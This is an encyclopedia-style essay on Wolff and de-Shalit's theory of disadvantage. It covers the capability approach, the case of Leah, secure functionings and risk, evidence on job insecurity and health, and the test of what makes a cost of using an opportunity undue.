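# Fertile functionings, corrosive disadvantage and capability security

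## Functionings, capabilities and the theory of disadvantage

Fertile functionings, corrosive disadvantage and capability security are concepts from theories in political philosophy that judge how well a person's life is going by what she is able to do and be, and not only by her income or contentment. A fertile functioning is an achievement that brings others with it, and a corrosive disadvantage is one that leads to further disadvantages. Capability security matters because a good is worth less to a person if she cannot count on keeping it. Jonathan Wolff, then a philosopher at University College London, and Avner de-Shalit, a political theorist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out the first two concepts in *Disadvantage* (2007). They wanted a version of egalitarian theory that a government could use.

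### Leah

Their book opens with a real case under changed names. Leah is twenty-five, the youngest child of North African immigrants who arrived in Israel penniless and settled in a small southern town. Her religious family pressed her to marry at eighteen, so she never finished school. When she failed to conceive within a year, her husband left. After a mystic told her that her name brought bad luck, she changed it to Lucky. She met a man the next day, married him and had a daughter, but he too left soon after the birth. Her father, ashamed and short of money, took a job guarding a supermarket entrance at a time when suicide bombers were killing such guards. He also insisted that she marry a third man, who was supposedly rich and whom she had never met. The man turned out to be thirty years older than her, unemployed and without savings, and he moved in with her parents.

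With more money, Leah could buy better food and clothes and enrol in college. But her father might forbid college, and if she went anyway, she might have to leave home and lose the only people who support her. Even with a qualification, she might face employers who discriminate. She is also depressed, and says that her gloom and poverty keep her from looking after her child.

Near the end of the book, Wolff and de-Shalit return to Leah and trace most of her disadvantage to a single dilemma. She keeps her place in her family and town by conforming to what they expect of women, but conforming has deprived her of an education and most of her say over her own life. Rebelling would endanger that place, which is the one good thing she has. A cash transfer would not resolve the dilemma. They instead suggest affordable child care, opportunities for study and work, and advice centres to replace the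 mystics, all of which she could use without breaking with her family. They admit that she might not use them.

### What a person can do and be

Wolff and de-Shalit start from the capability approach to describe what has gone wrong for Leah. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered this framework, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it further. Its basic unit is the functioning, which is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, caring for a child or having friends. The term is neutral, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* also lists being undernourished and belonging to a criminal network as functionings.

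Money and goods are means to functionings, and people differ in how well they can turn one into the other. A bicycle gives much more mobility to an able-bodied person who learned to ride as a child than to someone who cannot ride. This is the capability approach's main reason for not simply counting resources.

A capability is a person's real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not she uses it. Sen's standard example is a rich man who fasts, perhaps for religious reasons, and a destitute man who starves. The two may be equally undernourished, but only the rich man can choose to eat, and few people would want the state to treat them alike.

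A person's capability set consists of all the alternative combinations of functionings she could achieve. Wolff and de-Shalit imagine someone who has money for a theatre ticket or a good dinner, but not both. If 1 stands for a functioning achieved and 0 for one missed, in the order (play, nourishment), her capability set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 1). She has the capability for each functioning separately, but not for both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a harsher example, a poor single parent who can either earn enough to feed her children or stay at home and look after them properly. Leah faces the same kind of choice, between an education and her family's approval.

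Sen and Nussbaum prefer capabilities as the measure because they care about freedom as well as results. For Sen, the capability set represents a person's freedom to have well-being. Nussbaum asks what a woman is in a position to do, not only what she does. Many people also like how this measure divides responsibility between the state, which supplies the opportunity, and the citizen, who has no grounds for complaint if she passes it up.

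Wolff and de-Shalit are less persuaded by the example of the rich person who fasts. Such people rarely endanger their health, and social policy hardly needs a theory to justify not giving them food vouchers. Intuitions about them do not settle the politically serious cases, which involve people who damage their health by the way they live or who refuse paid work. Capabilities are also harder to assess in practice, because an observer can more or less see what someone does but has to infer what they could have done.

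The complaint about the fasting man seems fair, but the single parent is a better example of why capabilities matter, and her situation is common. Nobody could tell from her achievements alone whether she works long hours by preference or because she would otherwise have gone hungry. Wolff and de-Shalit keep the idea of opportunity alongside achieved functionings and try to make it more exact.

### Why cash cannot make good every loss

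Their first premise is that disadvantage is plural, meaning that it has several dimensions and that more of one good does not always make up for the lack of another. The opposing view, monism, puts every gain and loss on a single scale, either of satisfied preferences or of resources with a price. In *Interview with Jonathan Wolff*, Berges (2006) suggested that pluralism rules out cash as a universal remedy. Wolff replied that, in the book, the failures of cash are instead the argument for pluralism.

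The argument is that disadvantages do not all lie on one scale, because for some of them no sum of money is a proper remedy. If they did all lie on one scale, they would differ only in size. Money is a proper remedy for some disadvantages, such as a lost wage, and it comes in any amount, so a large enough sum would then be a proper remedy for every disadvantage.

Wolff and de-Shalit's argument depends mainly on the view that money cannot make up for some losses, which they defend with cases. People who have to leave their homes after a chemical spill often report losing a sense of place and of who they are, as well as the value of the house. A young man with cancer is delighted to discover that his employer's insurance will pay him a huge sum, but the money removes neither the scar nor the anxiety. Wolff told Berges that children from British orphanages very rarely reach university, and that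 paying them compensation would be the wrong way to correct this. In each case the person may welcome the payment but still have something to complain about, so the payment does not "discharge" their claim.

A harder case is that of disabled people kept out of work by inaccessible buildings and transport. Suppose that giving them cash would cost less than rebuilding, and that they say they would prefer it. Wolff and de-Shalit still have reservations about the cash, because work brings companionship, skills and a sense of contributing, and through these self-respect, whether or not people are aware of it. A monist will answer that cash gives everyone what they want, including taxpayers, and that it is high-handed to overrule the people one means to help. Wolff and de-Shalit grant that a monist may simply not share their intuitions. The evacuated families are stronger evidence, because they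 themselves report that money does not make up for all of their loss.

Wolff and de-Shalit's conclusion is modest. They accept that cash can fully replace a job that someone valued only for the pay. They also do not treat a shortage of Brie as a separate dimension of disadvantage just because a connoisseur refuses to eat Roquefort instead. For practical purposes, they group goods that can substitute for one another reasonably well.

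### Who is worst off?

Wolff and de-Shalit also start from the view that governments should attend first to the worst off. Egalitarians disagree about the ideal. Some want equal shares, some want absolute or weighted priority for those at the bottom, and some want everyone to have enough. Wolff and de-Shalit observe that as long as some people lack enough and budgets are finite, all these views lead to much the same policy in the short to medium term, which is to find the worst off and improve their position. How strong the priority should be remains open.

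Each premise looks harmless alone, but together they produce what Wolff and de-Shalit call the indexing problem. If disadvantage is plural, it is unclear who the worst off are. For example, a healthy man without friends may or may not be worse off than a sociable one in poor health. The philosopher John Rawls offered one solution by ranking goods, with basic liberties above income. Wolff and de-Shalit reply that the same problem arises within each rank. Extra police protection and a public budget for running for office are liberties of a sort, but they would not compensate disabled people for discrimination. So a government needs a list of the dimensions that matter, and some idea of which matter most.

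### The fourteen categories

Wolff and de-Shalit started from Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities. But they worried about whether a philosopher has the authority to decide what a good life contains, and about the bias of intellectuals. They therefore adapted reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases to each other until they fit. In Rawls's version a philosopher does this alone, whereas in their "dynamic public reflective equilibrium" members of the public contribute both intuitions and theories, the philosopher questions them, and the result stays open to revision.

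Before starting their interviews, Wolff and de-Shalit added three categories to Nussbaum's list because they thought it treated people too much as recipients. The first is doing good to others. Some severely disabled people mind very much that they cannot make a visitor a cup of tea. The second is being able to live within the law. A badly paid worker may evade tax or buy stolen goods to keep his children decently dressed, and he then cannot complain about his position without confessing to a crime. They added the third, understanding the law, after talking to people who work with asylum seekers.

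They then held thirty-eight long interviews in Israel and England between July 2004 and January 2005, and later about sixty more in Israel. They chose people who provide or receive services for the disadvantaged. Interviewees first named the essential functionings unprompted, then commented on a card with fourteen categories, and finally said what was missing.

The eleventh of the fourteen categories on the card was a decoy, "complete independence", defined as doing exactly as one wishes without anyone's help. It was there to catch interviewees who were agreeing to everything, and to check whether the authors had underrated libertarian ideals. Only a small minority endorsed it. In the final list, the authors replaced it with a category that came from the interviewees, being able to communicate, including in the local language. The book gives the example of a Russian immigrant to Israel who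 asked to go to prison for eighteen months so that he would have to complete a course against drinking, but then could not follow the Hebrew.

The interviewees questioned some of the remaining categories. Two lawyers rejected living within the law because many lawbreakers live well. Some interviewees were puzzled that critical reflection on one's life counted as essential when so few people seem to manage it. Most thought relations with other species were unimportant, though a formerly homeless interviewee said that caring for a dog teaches homeless people responsibility.

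To find the most important categories, Wolff and de-Shalit asked each person to name three, because a looser question had produced long lists. Six categories stood out.

| Category | What it covers | Origin | Among the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Living to a normal age | Nussbaum | Yes |
| Bodily health | Health, food, shelter | Nussbaum | Yes |
| Bodily integrity | Free movement, safety from assault, reproductive choice | Nussbaum | Yes |
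| Sense, imagination and thought | An educated use of the mind, free expression | Nussbaum | Yes |
| Emotions | Attachment to people and things | Nussbaum | No |
| Practical reason | Reflecting on and planning one's life | Nussbaum | No |
| Affiliation | Belonging with others, being respected | Nussbaum | Yes |
| Other species | Concern for animals, plants and nature | Nussbaum | No |
| Play | Laughter and recreation | Nussbaum | No |
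| Control over one's environment | Political participation, property, equal access to work | Nussbaum | Yes |
| Doing good to others | Caring for others, showing gratitude | Added before the interviews | No |
| Living within the law | A decent life without having to break the law | Added before the interviews | No |
| Understanding the law | A general grasp of its demands and opportunities | Added before the interviews | No |
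| Communication | Making oneself understood, speaking the local language | Interviews | No |

Wolff and de-Shalit rightly claim no statistical significance for this, since they did not sample at random. About forty of the later interviewees were social work students who answered in writing after discussing the research with them for ninety minutes, so the students' agreement is weak confirmation. Wolff and de-Shalit also had to decide which category answers such as "housing" or "education" belonged to, and they placed many of these under affiliation and control over one's environment. Interviewees meant different things by affiliation, from an active community to a few good friends. The six are best read as a reasonable first list that a government could test on a larger scale.

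Several interviewees added that these six matter less as parts of a good life than as preconditions for everything else, which is close to the idea of fertile functionings.

### The definition

Wolff and de-Shalit define disadvantage as a lack of genuine opportunity for secure functionings. An opportunity is genuine only if taking it would not harm a person's other functionings more than it is reasonable to ask. By this standard, college was hardly open to Leah. They include "secure" because exceptional exposure to loss is a disadvantage even when the loss never comes. Leah's father was exposed in this way because he fed his family by standing where the bombers would arrive.

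Some functionings are fertile, meaning that once secure they improve or secure others, so helping someone with one functioning can benefit several. Corrosive disadvantages are those that cause further disadvantages in other areas of life. Capability security, Nussbaum's name for a concern close to Wolff and de-Shalit's, requires that people be able to count on having their capabilities both now and in the future.

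## Secure functionings: why risk is itself a disadvantage

Wolff and de-Shalit include the word "secure" in their definition of disadvantage because they think Sen's theory leaves out a person's freedom to keep a functioning once she has achieved it. Capability theorists pay much more attention to whether she is free to achieve it in the first place. Wolff and de-Shalit discuss the freedom to keep functionings in the third chapter of *Disadvantage*, which is about risk.

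### People who have to take risks

Their first two cases come from Sen's writing. In the Sundarban, a forest on the southern edge of Bangladesh and West Bengal, very poor people live by collecting wild honey, which fetches a decent price in the city. Royal Bengal tigers, which are protected by a hunting ban, also live in the forest and kill fifty or more people there every year. The other case is a Muslim day labourer in Dhaka, where Sen lived as a child. The man knew it was dangerous to look for work in a Hindu neighbourhood during a time of unrest, but his family would otherwise have starved. He went, and Hindus stabbed him in the street. He later died.

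Sen does not dwell on the role of risk in these stories. Wolff and de-Shalit point out that without the tigers or the men with knives, nothing would distinguish these people from perhaps hundreds of millions of others who are just as poor. Their main disadvantage is the danger, which a honey gatherer faces even on days when he comes home unhurt.

Wolff and de-Shalit add the case of a Bedouin tent village in Israel's north-eastern Negev. Sewage and chemical waste from settlements and industries south of Hebron ran into an open gorge near the village and contaminated the wells. To avoid the gorge, the children had to take a different route to school, across a busy road. The families could hardly move away, because their identity was bound up with the place, most of the Negev was closed to them as military zone, nature reserve or kibbutz land, and they had no houses to sell to pay for new ones.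 An organisation of law students later took the state to the Supreme Court on the villagers' behalf and won. In Wolff and de-Shalit's view, the villagers were disadvantaged whether or not they knew of the risks, and however well they were doing at the time.

Wolff and de-Shalit conclude from these cases that a person is disadvantaged if one of her functionings is insecure against her will, or if she can secure it only by making her other functionings insecure, in a way that other people do not have to accept. She is disadvantaged even if the feared event never happens. On their account, a functioning is secure if she can expect to sustain it if she tries, without putting her other functionings at undue risk. How secure it is depends on her chance of success and on what she has to sacrifice to get that chance.

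### Which risks count

Wolff and de-Shalit count only involuntary risks as disadvantages, because they do not want to rid human life of risk. Starting a relationship is risky and having children more so, but it would be odd to call either a disadvantage. They also leave out risks that people take for the thrill or in the hope of a greater gain. They accept that some women may feel disadvantaged because others have not allowed them to take enough risks, but they set this point aside.

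The labourer in Dhaka chose to go out, but his risk can still count as involuntary. Wolff and de-Shalit say that a person is forced to take a risk when she has no reasonable alternative, even if nobody uses force on her. If the labourer had stayed at home, his family would have gone without food. We also need this test to decide what counts as a risk taken for gain. The honey gatherers go into the forest to get honey to sell, so in one sense they hope to gain, as does an executive who leaves a safe job to start a company. But the executive, unlike them, could have stayed where she was and lived well.

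The main concern is exceptional risks, which fall only, or more heavily, on part of the population. A war that threatens everybody makes everybody worse off than before, and a government may have to redirect a great deal of money to deal with it. But it does not by itself make anyone worse off than their neighbours.

One risk can be bigger than another because it is more likely, because the harm would be more serious, or because it carries further risks. For example, a person who has just become homeless may be as healthy as anybody else but now has to cope with bad weather and violence on the street. Wolff and de-Shalit think that these further risks are often what frightens people most, and that many people who would accept a one-off danger want to avoid a continuing one.

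### Six effects of living with risk

A risk can harm people by making them anxious, even if the feared event never happens. A tenant whose landlord could evict her at any time may have no shelter next month, and she is likely to be anxious now. The anxiety may well be the worst part of her insecurity, because many feared events never happen but the fear can be there every day. It can damage her mental and physical health and spoil her leisure. Anxiety also need not be proportionate to the danger. People often worry more about cancer from nuclear power stations than about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from granite under their homes and may be the larger risk.

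Fear also leads people to take precautions, which have drawbacks of their own. Some precautions make the feared event less likely or less severe. Someone afraid of being attacked on the street may travel only by taxi, which is expensive, or stay at home and miss opportunities. Staying at home can even be fatal, as it apparently was in high-crime areas during the Chicago heat wave of 1995. Other precautions don't reduce the danger but make it easier to recover afterwards. Insurance is the usual example, but a man who fears that illness will reduce his family's income may instead take a second job and see less of his wife and children.

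Ortiz-Escobar, Chavarria and colleagues (2026), in *A Social Justice Approach to Assistive Technology and Well-Being*, describe precautions of this kind among blind and partially sighted people in Cali, one of the most violent cities in Colombia. They interviewed nineteen people and sorted the responses using Wolff and de-Shalit's idea of an insecure functioning. One participant said her phone tells her when the bus is coming and where to get off. But a man of thirty-seven used no navigation apps, because holding a phone to his ear in public would make him an easy target for thieves. Two women kept their phones in their pockets and listened through headphones hidden under their hair. Not everyone was so cautious, and one man joked that blind people do not get robbed if they are careful. But the risk of theft deprives the man who avoids navigation apps of their help every time he goes out,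 whether or not a thief is near.

Wolff and de-Shalit call the next effect "planning blight", a term from town planning. While the authorities are considering a new road, hardly anyone will buy a house near the possible route, so the owners are stuck until a decision comes. Similarly, people who are unsure of their job or home may put off marriage or children until things settle, which may be perfectly rational. The last effect, "paralysis of the will", is an extreme form that is not rational. After uncertainty in many parts of her life, a person may stop planning even where planning would work, because the world has begun to seem beyond her control.

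The effects of risk are worst for people who are already doing badly. Losing a friend to death or emigration matters more to someone who has only a few, and flu kills the sick more often than the healthy. People with little also have stronger reasons to try to improve their position, and trying to do so can expose them to new risks.

### Three kinds of insecurity

Wolff and de-Shalit also sort insecurity by how many functionings it involves. In the simplest kind, one specific functioning is at risk. For example, a day labourer or an adjunct professor may lose their work at any time.

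A cross-category risk spreads from one functioning to others. If a person buys food with her wages, a threat to her job is also a threat to her nutrition. Such risks are closely related to corrosive disadvantages, in which the disadvantage itself spreads.

An inverse cross-category risk arises when a person endangers one functioning by trying to protect another. The honey gatherers and the labourer risked their lives to feed their families, and the Bedouin risked their health to keep their homes. Unlike an ordinary cross-category risk, it usually begins with something the person does. The risk arises because a capability set consists of combinations of functionings. The play and the dinner illustrate the same point, but poor people often have to choose between things they cannot do without.

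Wolff and de-Shalit's main evidence for inverse risk comes from the Brookdale Institute, an Israeli centre for applied social research. During an economic crisis in 2002–3, a fifth of Israeli families could no longer be sure of feeding their children properly. These families did not necessarily go hungry, but they bought cheap food such as rice and pasta, and on average consumed 55 per cent as much calcium and 65 per cent as much protein as people who could afford a proper diet. Diabetes was more than twice as common in families whose diet was higher in carbohydrates. To protect their food supply, 24 per cent of families gave up other basic needs, such as medical supplies and continuous electricity, and many chose not to pay their mortgages.

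The Adva Center, which monitors equality in Israel, found a similar squeeze in household budgets for 2001. Families on income support spent 62 per cent of their income on food, housing and clothes, against 47 per cent for the average family. They spent 52 per cent as much as the average family on health and 56 per cent as much on education.

Some of these figures are better evidence for inverse risk than others. Poor families may have more diabetes for reasons other than diet. The budget figures would look much the same if the families had low but steady incomes. The families who gave up medicine or electricity to eat are better evidence, because they exchanged one functioning for another. A government that checked only whether they had enough food would have missed the problem.

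Wolff and de-Shalit also note that in England and Wales, people on low incomes use private cars much less than richer people do but are more likely to die in traffic accidents. Their explanation, which is largely a guess, is that the poor drive older, badly maintained cars because they have spent their money on food. If the deaths include pedestrians, busy roads in poor neighbourhoods might explain as much of the difference.

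### The functioning map

Wolff and de-Shalit represent security with a bar chart that they call a functioning map. Each bar stands for one functioning. Its height shows the person's level, as a percentile from 0 to 99 within her society. Its width shows her security, meaning her present power to sustain that level if she tries. Someone who faces the average risk for her society has a bar of average width. For employment, an employee of a medium-sized company might have an average bar, a casual labourer a thin one, and a full professor with tenure a very wide one. Wolff and de-Shalit intend the map as an illustration, since precise figures are rarely available.

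Wolff and de-Shalit reject multiplying the level of a functioning by the probability of keeping it to get an "expected functioning", on the model of economists' expected utility. This is partly because nobody knows the probabilities in most cases, but they would reject it even with good figures, because a single number loses information that matters. Their example is two people with the same expected income, one with a high but insecure income and the other with a lower but safer one.

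Suppose that a clerk earns £30,000 every year, while a freelance translator earns £50,000 in a good year and nothing in a bad one. Each year has a 60 per cent chance of being good, so the translator's expected income is 0.6 × £50,000 = £30,000, the same as the clerk's. If food and rent cost £20,000 a year and neither has savings, the clerk can always pay for them, but the translator cannot in a bad year. Her chance of getting through three years without a bad one is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. In a good year she earns more than the clerk, but her income is much less secure.

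An economist would object to using expected income, because an extra pound usually matters less to people the more they have. One common way to allow for this is to take the square root of income before averaging. The clerk then scores √30,000, or about 173, and the translator 0.6 × √50,000, or about 134, so a single figure can reflect the translator's risk. But a cleaner with a secure income of £18,000 also scores √18,000, or about 134. The cleaner needs higher pay, whereas the translator needs some protection against bad years, and their scores don't show this difference. Recording level and security separately preserves it, and leaves open whether one of the two is worse off overall, which Wolff and de-Shalit do not want to settle at this stage.

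The map shows how people fare relative to others in their society, so a war that endangered everyone equally would leave every bar unchanged. A honey gatherer's map might also show an adequate bar for nutrition and a thin one for life, but it would not show that he risks his life to eat.

### Job insecurity as a test

Wolff and de-Shalit's standard example of insecurity without loss is a casual employee who earns the same as a permanent colleague and never becomes unemployed. They hold that the two workers are in quite different situations. Epidemiologists have since gathered much evidence on whether insecure workers are less healthy.

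*Employment and working conditions and risk of suicidal behaviors* (2026), a systematic review of 27 longitudinal studies, found that job insecurity was associated with 1.64 times the risk of suicide (95 per cent confidence interval 1.36 to 1.96). Job loss was associated with 2.27 times the risk, but that estimate was much less precise (1.12 to 4.61). The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for insecurity and moderate for job loss. Job insecurity is also associated with less extreme outcomes. *Perceived job insecurity, unemployment and depressive symptoms* (Kim and von dem Knesebeck, 2015) pooled longitudinal studies and found that insecurity and unemployment were both significant risks for depressive symptoms, with signs of publication bias only in the research on unemployment. Another meta-analysis, by Rönnblad and colleagues, found that the odds of mental ill health were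 1.52 times as high among employees who considered their jobs insecure.

These figures do not quite test the claim, because some people who felt insecure will have later lost their jobs, and the job loss may have done the damage. Mikucka, Arránz Becker and Wolf (2025), in *Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity*, come closer to isolating the effect of insecurity. They used survey data from 2002 to 2020 on 12,624 people of working age in Germany, each observed for at least nine years. They compared each person with herself at other times, so fixed differences between people, such as personality, could not explain the result. They also accounted separately for spells of unemployment.

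When people were worried about losing their jobs, their mental health was 1.92 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100, and their physical health was 1.57 points lower. When they were unemployed, the drops were 4.62 and 3.18 points. The drops during job insecurity were therefore between two fifths and half the size of those during unemployment. After a single report of insecurity, about 20 per cent of the short-term drop in mental health and 29 per cent of the drop in physical health remained once the worry had ended. After four reports, the lasting loss of physical health was as large as the short-term one.

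The changes are small, since 1.92 points is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Mikucka and colleagues measured worry and health at the same time, so some people may have begun to worry about their jobs because they had fallen ill. *Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms*, a Swedish study, provides some support for this. Among older workers, depressive symptoms predicted later job insecurity better than insecurity predicted later symptoms. Job insecurity was more strongly associated with depressive symptoms over time among younger workers than among older ones.

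Other evidence is less favourable to Wolff and de-Shalit. In *Prepartum working conditions predict mental health symptoms 14 months postpartum*, a study of first-time parents, job insecurity during pregnancy no longer predicted symptoms once the researchers controlled for symptoms the parents already had. This may be too strict a test, because insecurity could have caused some of those earlier symptoms. IZA World of Labor's *Health effects of job insecurity*, an overview for policymakers, reasonably concludes that some studies confirm a causal effect, particularly on mental health, but many do not prove causation.

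Nearly all of this research concerns people who feel insecure. A fixed-term contract is a more objective sign of insecurity, but the three studies of such contracts described in *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health* had mixed results. Among 107,828 public employees in Finland, those on fixed-term contracts were no more likely to take sick leave or retire because of depression. Two much smaller studies, in the United States and Sweden, found more depressive symptoms, which may be a more sensitive measure. So the evidence gives fair support to what Wolff and de-Shalit say about fear, but it has little bearing on workers who do not know or do not mind that their jobs are insecure.

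### Whether risk without loss harms anybody

People who do not know of a danger also raise the main philosophical difficulty. If someone never learns of the danger, takes no precautions and never suffers the loss, it is hard to say how she is worse off. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that she has suffered no harm, because risk alone cannot interfere with her interests. In Rowe's example, Beth drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who is unaware of her. Beth may well wrong Adam, but on this view she does not harm him.

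Several philosophers disagree. John Oberdiek, a philosopher of law, argues that a risk limits a person's options even if she is unaware of it and nothing happens, much as traps laid where she might walk would. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, replies that this is a metaphor, since the person sometimes has as many choices as before. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends the view that an unwanted risk can harm people, but admits that this view is widely unpopular.

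Stefansson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies to Rowe that whether a risk can itself be a harm depends on what an objective probability is. Writers on the ethics of risk usually treat it as a frequency. On this view, if Adam has a 10 per cent risk of a heart attack, 10 per cent of people who resemble him in the relevant ways have one. This is a fact about a group, and it is not obvious how such a fact could make life worse for a member who stays well. Stefansson thinks that on a better understanding of probability the risk can be a harm in itself.

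*On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari 2021) distinguishes the claim that risk is itself a loss of well-being from the claim that it has harmful consequences for those who bear it. Most of Wolff and de-Shalit's account depends only on the second claim. Apart from the loss itself, all the effects they describe can occur even if the feared event does not. Adam has no fear and takes no precautions, whereas a honey gatherer knows about the tigers every time he has to enter the forest.

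Rowe's argument does threaten their claim that the Bedouin villagers were disadvantaged whether or not they knew of the danger. If the children had drunk from the wells for years without anyone knowing of the chemicals, and none had fallen ill, it would be hard to name anything in their lives that had gone worse.

The best reply is probably that a person can be disadvantaged without being harmed. A government has to decide whether to clean the wells before anyone can know which children will fall ill. At that point, the risk is what distinguishes this village from one with clean water, and it is a good reason to help this village first. That is enough for public policy, but Wolff and de-Shalit seem to want more. They hold that a person's prospects of keeping her functionings are part of what matters for her, and the reply does not establish this for someone who never notices the danger and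 is never harmed by it.

### Counting anxiety twice

Another objection is that if insecurity and the anxiety it causes are both disadvantages, Wolff and de-Shalit may seem to count one misfortune twice.

Risk and anxiety appear in different places on the functioning map. A threat to a woman's job makes her employment bar thinner, while her anxiety lowers the bars for emotions and health. Either can change without the other. A worker who has not heard that her factory is about to close has a thin employment bar and no anxiety. Someone who lies awake over a very safe nuclear power station is anxious, although her health is no less secure than her neighbour's. A woman who always takes taxis has less money but is safer on the street, so her bar for bodily integrity should widen as her income falls. Counting both the fares and the full risk she would have run on foot would overstate her disadvantage.

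The problem is harder over a whole life. Suppose a man spends three years in fear of dismissal and then loses his job. Adding the earlier risk to the later loss seems to count the dismissal twice. If he keeps the job instead, it is unclear whether the risk should still count as a disadvantage during those three years once the danger has passed. Wolff and de-Shalit mostly avoid this puzzle because their map shows a person's situation at one time, and they do not add its bars into a total.

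Measurement can also cause double counting. Mikucka and colleagues identified insecure workers by asking how concerned they were about their job security. This suited their purpose, but if a government used the same question to draw its maps, one answer would set the width of the employment bar and help set the height of the bar for emotions. The government would do better to estimate the width from how often employers dismiss people on each type of contract, and to ask about worry separately.

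## When a capability is real and when it is only nominal

A person can have a capability in name only, either because using it would require an unreasonable sacrifice or because she can use it now but cannot count on keeping it. In Wolff and de-Shalit's phrase "genuine opportunity for secure functionings", "genuine" addresses the first problem and "secure" the second.

### Three ways to acquire land

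The fourth chapter of *Disadvantage* is about the burden of turning opportunities into functionings. Wolff and de-Shalit argue that governments can seldom supply anything but opportunities, although capability theorists often contrast supplying opportunities with supplying the functionings themselves. No government can guarantee that people are well nourished without force-feeding them, and some children leave compulsory schooling unable to read. So a person nearly always has to make some effort to turn what the state offers into a functioning, and that effort may be trivial or exhausting.

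Wolff and de-Shalit imagine three societies that give every citizen an opportunity to acquire land. In the first, a citizen registers with a central agency and receives a parcel. In the second, she has to work the land through a long and tiring process, as in John Locke's theory that people come to own what they mix their labour with. In the third, land is scarce and very expensive, but she can eventually buy some if she finds a job, saves and makes other sacrifices. The word "capability" fits all three, yet it would be odd if political philosophers had nothing to say about which arrangement is best. They conclude that a theory of justice based on opportunity is incomplete until it specifies what people must do to use their opportunities.

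This criticism is a little unfair to Sen. His capability sets do show that a citizen of the market society can have land or leisure but not both, though they don't determine which of the two a government may expect her to give up.

### The single mother and the candle

An obvious answer is that people should bear the consequences of their own choices. Philosophers have debated this mostly through the example of expensive tastes, such as those of someone who is satisfied only by champagne when others are happy with beer. G. A. Cohen and Richard Arneson hold that whether he should bear the consequences depends on how he acquired the taste. If he cultivated it deliberately, he had the opportunity to be content with beer and gave it up. Ronald Dworkin asks instead whether he identifies with the taste or regards it as an unwelcome craving.

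Wolff and de-Shalit think that neither approach can guide policy, partly because nobody could gather the necessary information. Suppose a man eats nothing but lentils on principle and ends up in hospital. He may have adopted the diet because of his religion, and joined the religion because of a childhood trauma. Perhaps his father, who may have been out of work because of government policy, beat him. The inquiry has no natural end, and Wolff and de-Shalit call it a "metaphysical swamp".

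These approaches also give harsh results in an unequal society. Wolff and de-Shalit imagine an unemployed single mother with no savings who turns down a menial, badly paid full-time job some distance from her home because she wants to see her young children to school and look after them in the holidays. She chose this and identifies with her role as a mother, so on either approach she should bear the consequences. Wolff and de-Shalit expect many people to find this too harsh, given how poor she is. One of their interviewees, a single mother in an Israeli development town, had given up better jobs for a similar reason. She feared that her children would otherwise get bored, leave school and drift into crime.

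Having below-average opportunities for one's society does not always excuse a person from responsibility. Wolff and de-Shalit give the example of a person who suspects, as he leaves the house, that he has left a candle burning near a pile of newspapers. He knows the danger but cannot be bothered to look in the kitchen, and the fire destroys several homes, including his own. Even if he is among the worst off in his society, it would be bizarre and patronising to say that he bears no responsibility.

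One could excuse only people whose poverty led them to choose as they did, which might cover the mother but not the owner of the candle. But then someone could blame all his bad decisions on depression caused by poverty, and that claim would be as hard to check as the story of the man with the lentils.

### What makes a cost undue

Wolff and de-Shalit therefore separate what people are morally responsible for from what burdens a government may leave them with. They ask whether it is reasonable to expect the mother to take the job, not whether she chose to stay at home. A person has a genuine opportunity for a functioning only if pursuing it would not place an unreasonable burden on her other functionings, including how secure they are. Otherwise, she has only a formal opportunity.

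Whether a burden is undue depends first on how much it would damage a person's other secure functionings. It also depends on how well she is doing, in absolute terms and compared with others, since a risk that would be prohibitive for a poor person may be tolerable for a comfortable one. The burden on other people if she does not act counts too, as do her moral and social obligations and any special excuses she has. Moral responsibility still matters, but often only a little, especially when nobody can be sure about it.

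The job would pay the mother's rent and food bills, so she has a formal opportunity for shelter and nourishment. But it would endanger her emotional well-being, her ability to care for others, possibly her health, and her children's functionings. Wolff and de-Shalit find a strong case for supporting her, provided that this does not force other people into even worse risks. They argue that whether a job would also make her feel part of the community depends on the job, and that eight hours a day in a freezing slaughterhouse is more likely to alienate her. The candle case leads to the opposite conclusion, because looking round the door would have taken almost no effort and failing to look led to several families losing their homes.

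A government may use this test to treat someone who unreasonably declines a genuine opportunity as if she had taken it, but it will rarely treat someone who has done better than anyone could expect as if he were still badly off. Wolff and de-Shalit imagine neighbours in two poorly insulated houses. One pays to insulate his house, while the other spends similar time and money on cable television. The next year the government announces grants for insulation. A refund for the first neighbour might be fair, but only the second now needs help, and it seems reasonable to give him the grant. Wolff and de-Shalit therefore decide whom to support by looking at people's secure functionings, and consider opportunity only when someone has declined it without good reason, which makes their theory more of a functioning view than its definition suggests.

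### Who decides what is reasonable

The obvious objection is that the test depends entirely on what counts as "reasonable". Wolff and de-Shalit list what to consider but not how much weight to give each consideration. Two people could agree on how long the mother's bus journey would take, what a childminder charges and how her children would fare, and still disagree about whether she should take the job. A minister who wanted to cut her benefits could accept the whole test and still cut them. Similarly, the test can take into account how many years someone would have to save to buy land, but it provides no way to decide how many years are too many.

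Wolff and de-Shalit reply that a democratic political process will have to make the guidelines more precise, and that the results may properly differ from one society to another. They also want this process to produce general policies, which at least let people know what to expect. If officials judged every case on its merits, their decisions could be partial and inconsistent, and people would resent the intrusion.

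This is a good answer to who should draw the line, because no formula can determine how long a journey to work is too long, and the people who have to live with the rule should have a say in it. But a majority's decision cannot make a cost reasonable. Otherwise a parliament could turn the mother's formal opportunity into a genuine one by voting to end her support, and she could no longer complain of being disadvantaged. The vote has to be a fallible attempt to apply the considerations, so that critics can appeal to them against the result. In practice, too, the people for whom a cost is heaviest often have little political influence. Wolff and de-Shalit consulted disadvantaged people about which functionings matter, and a government could consult them about costs in the same way.

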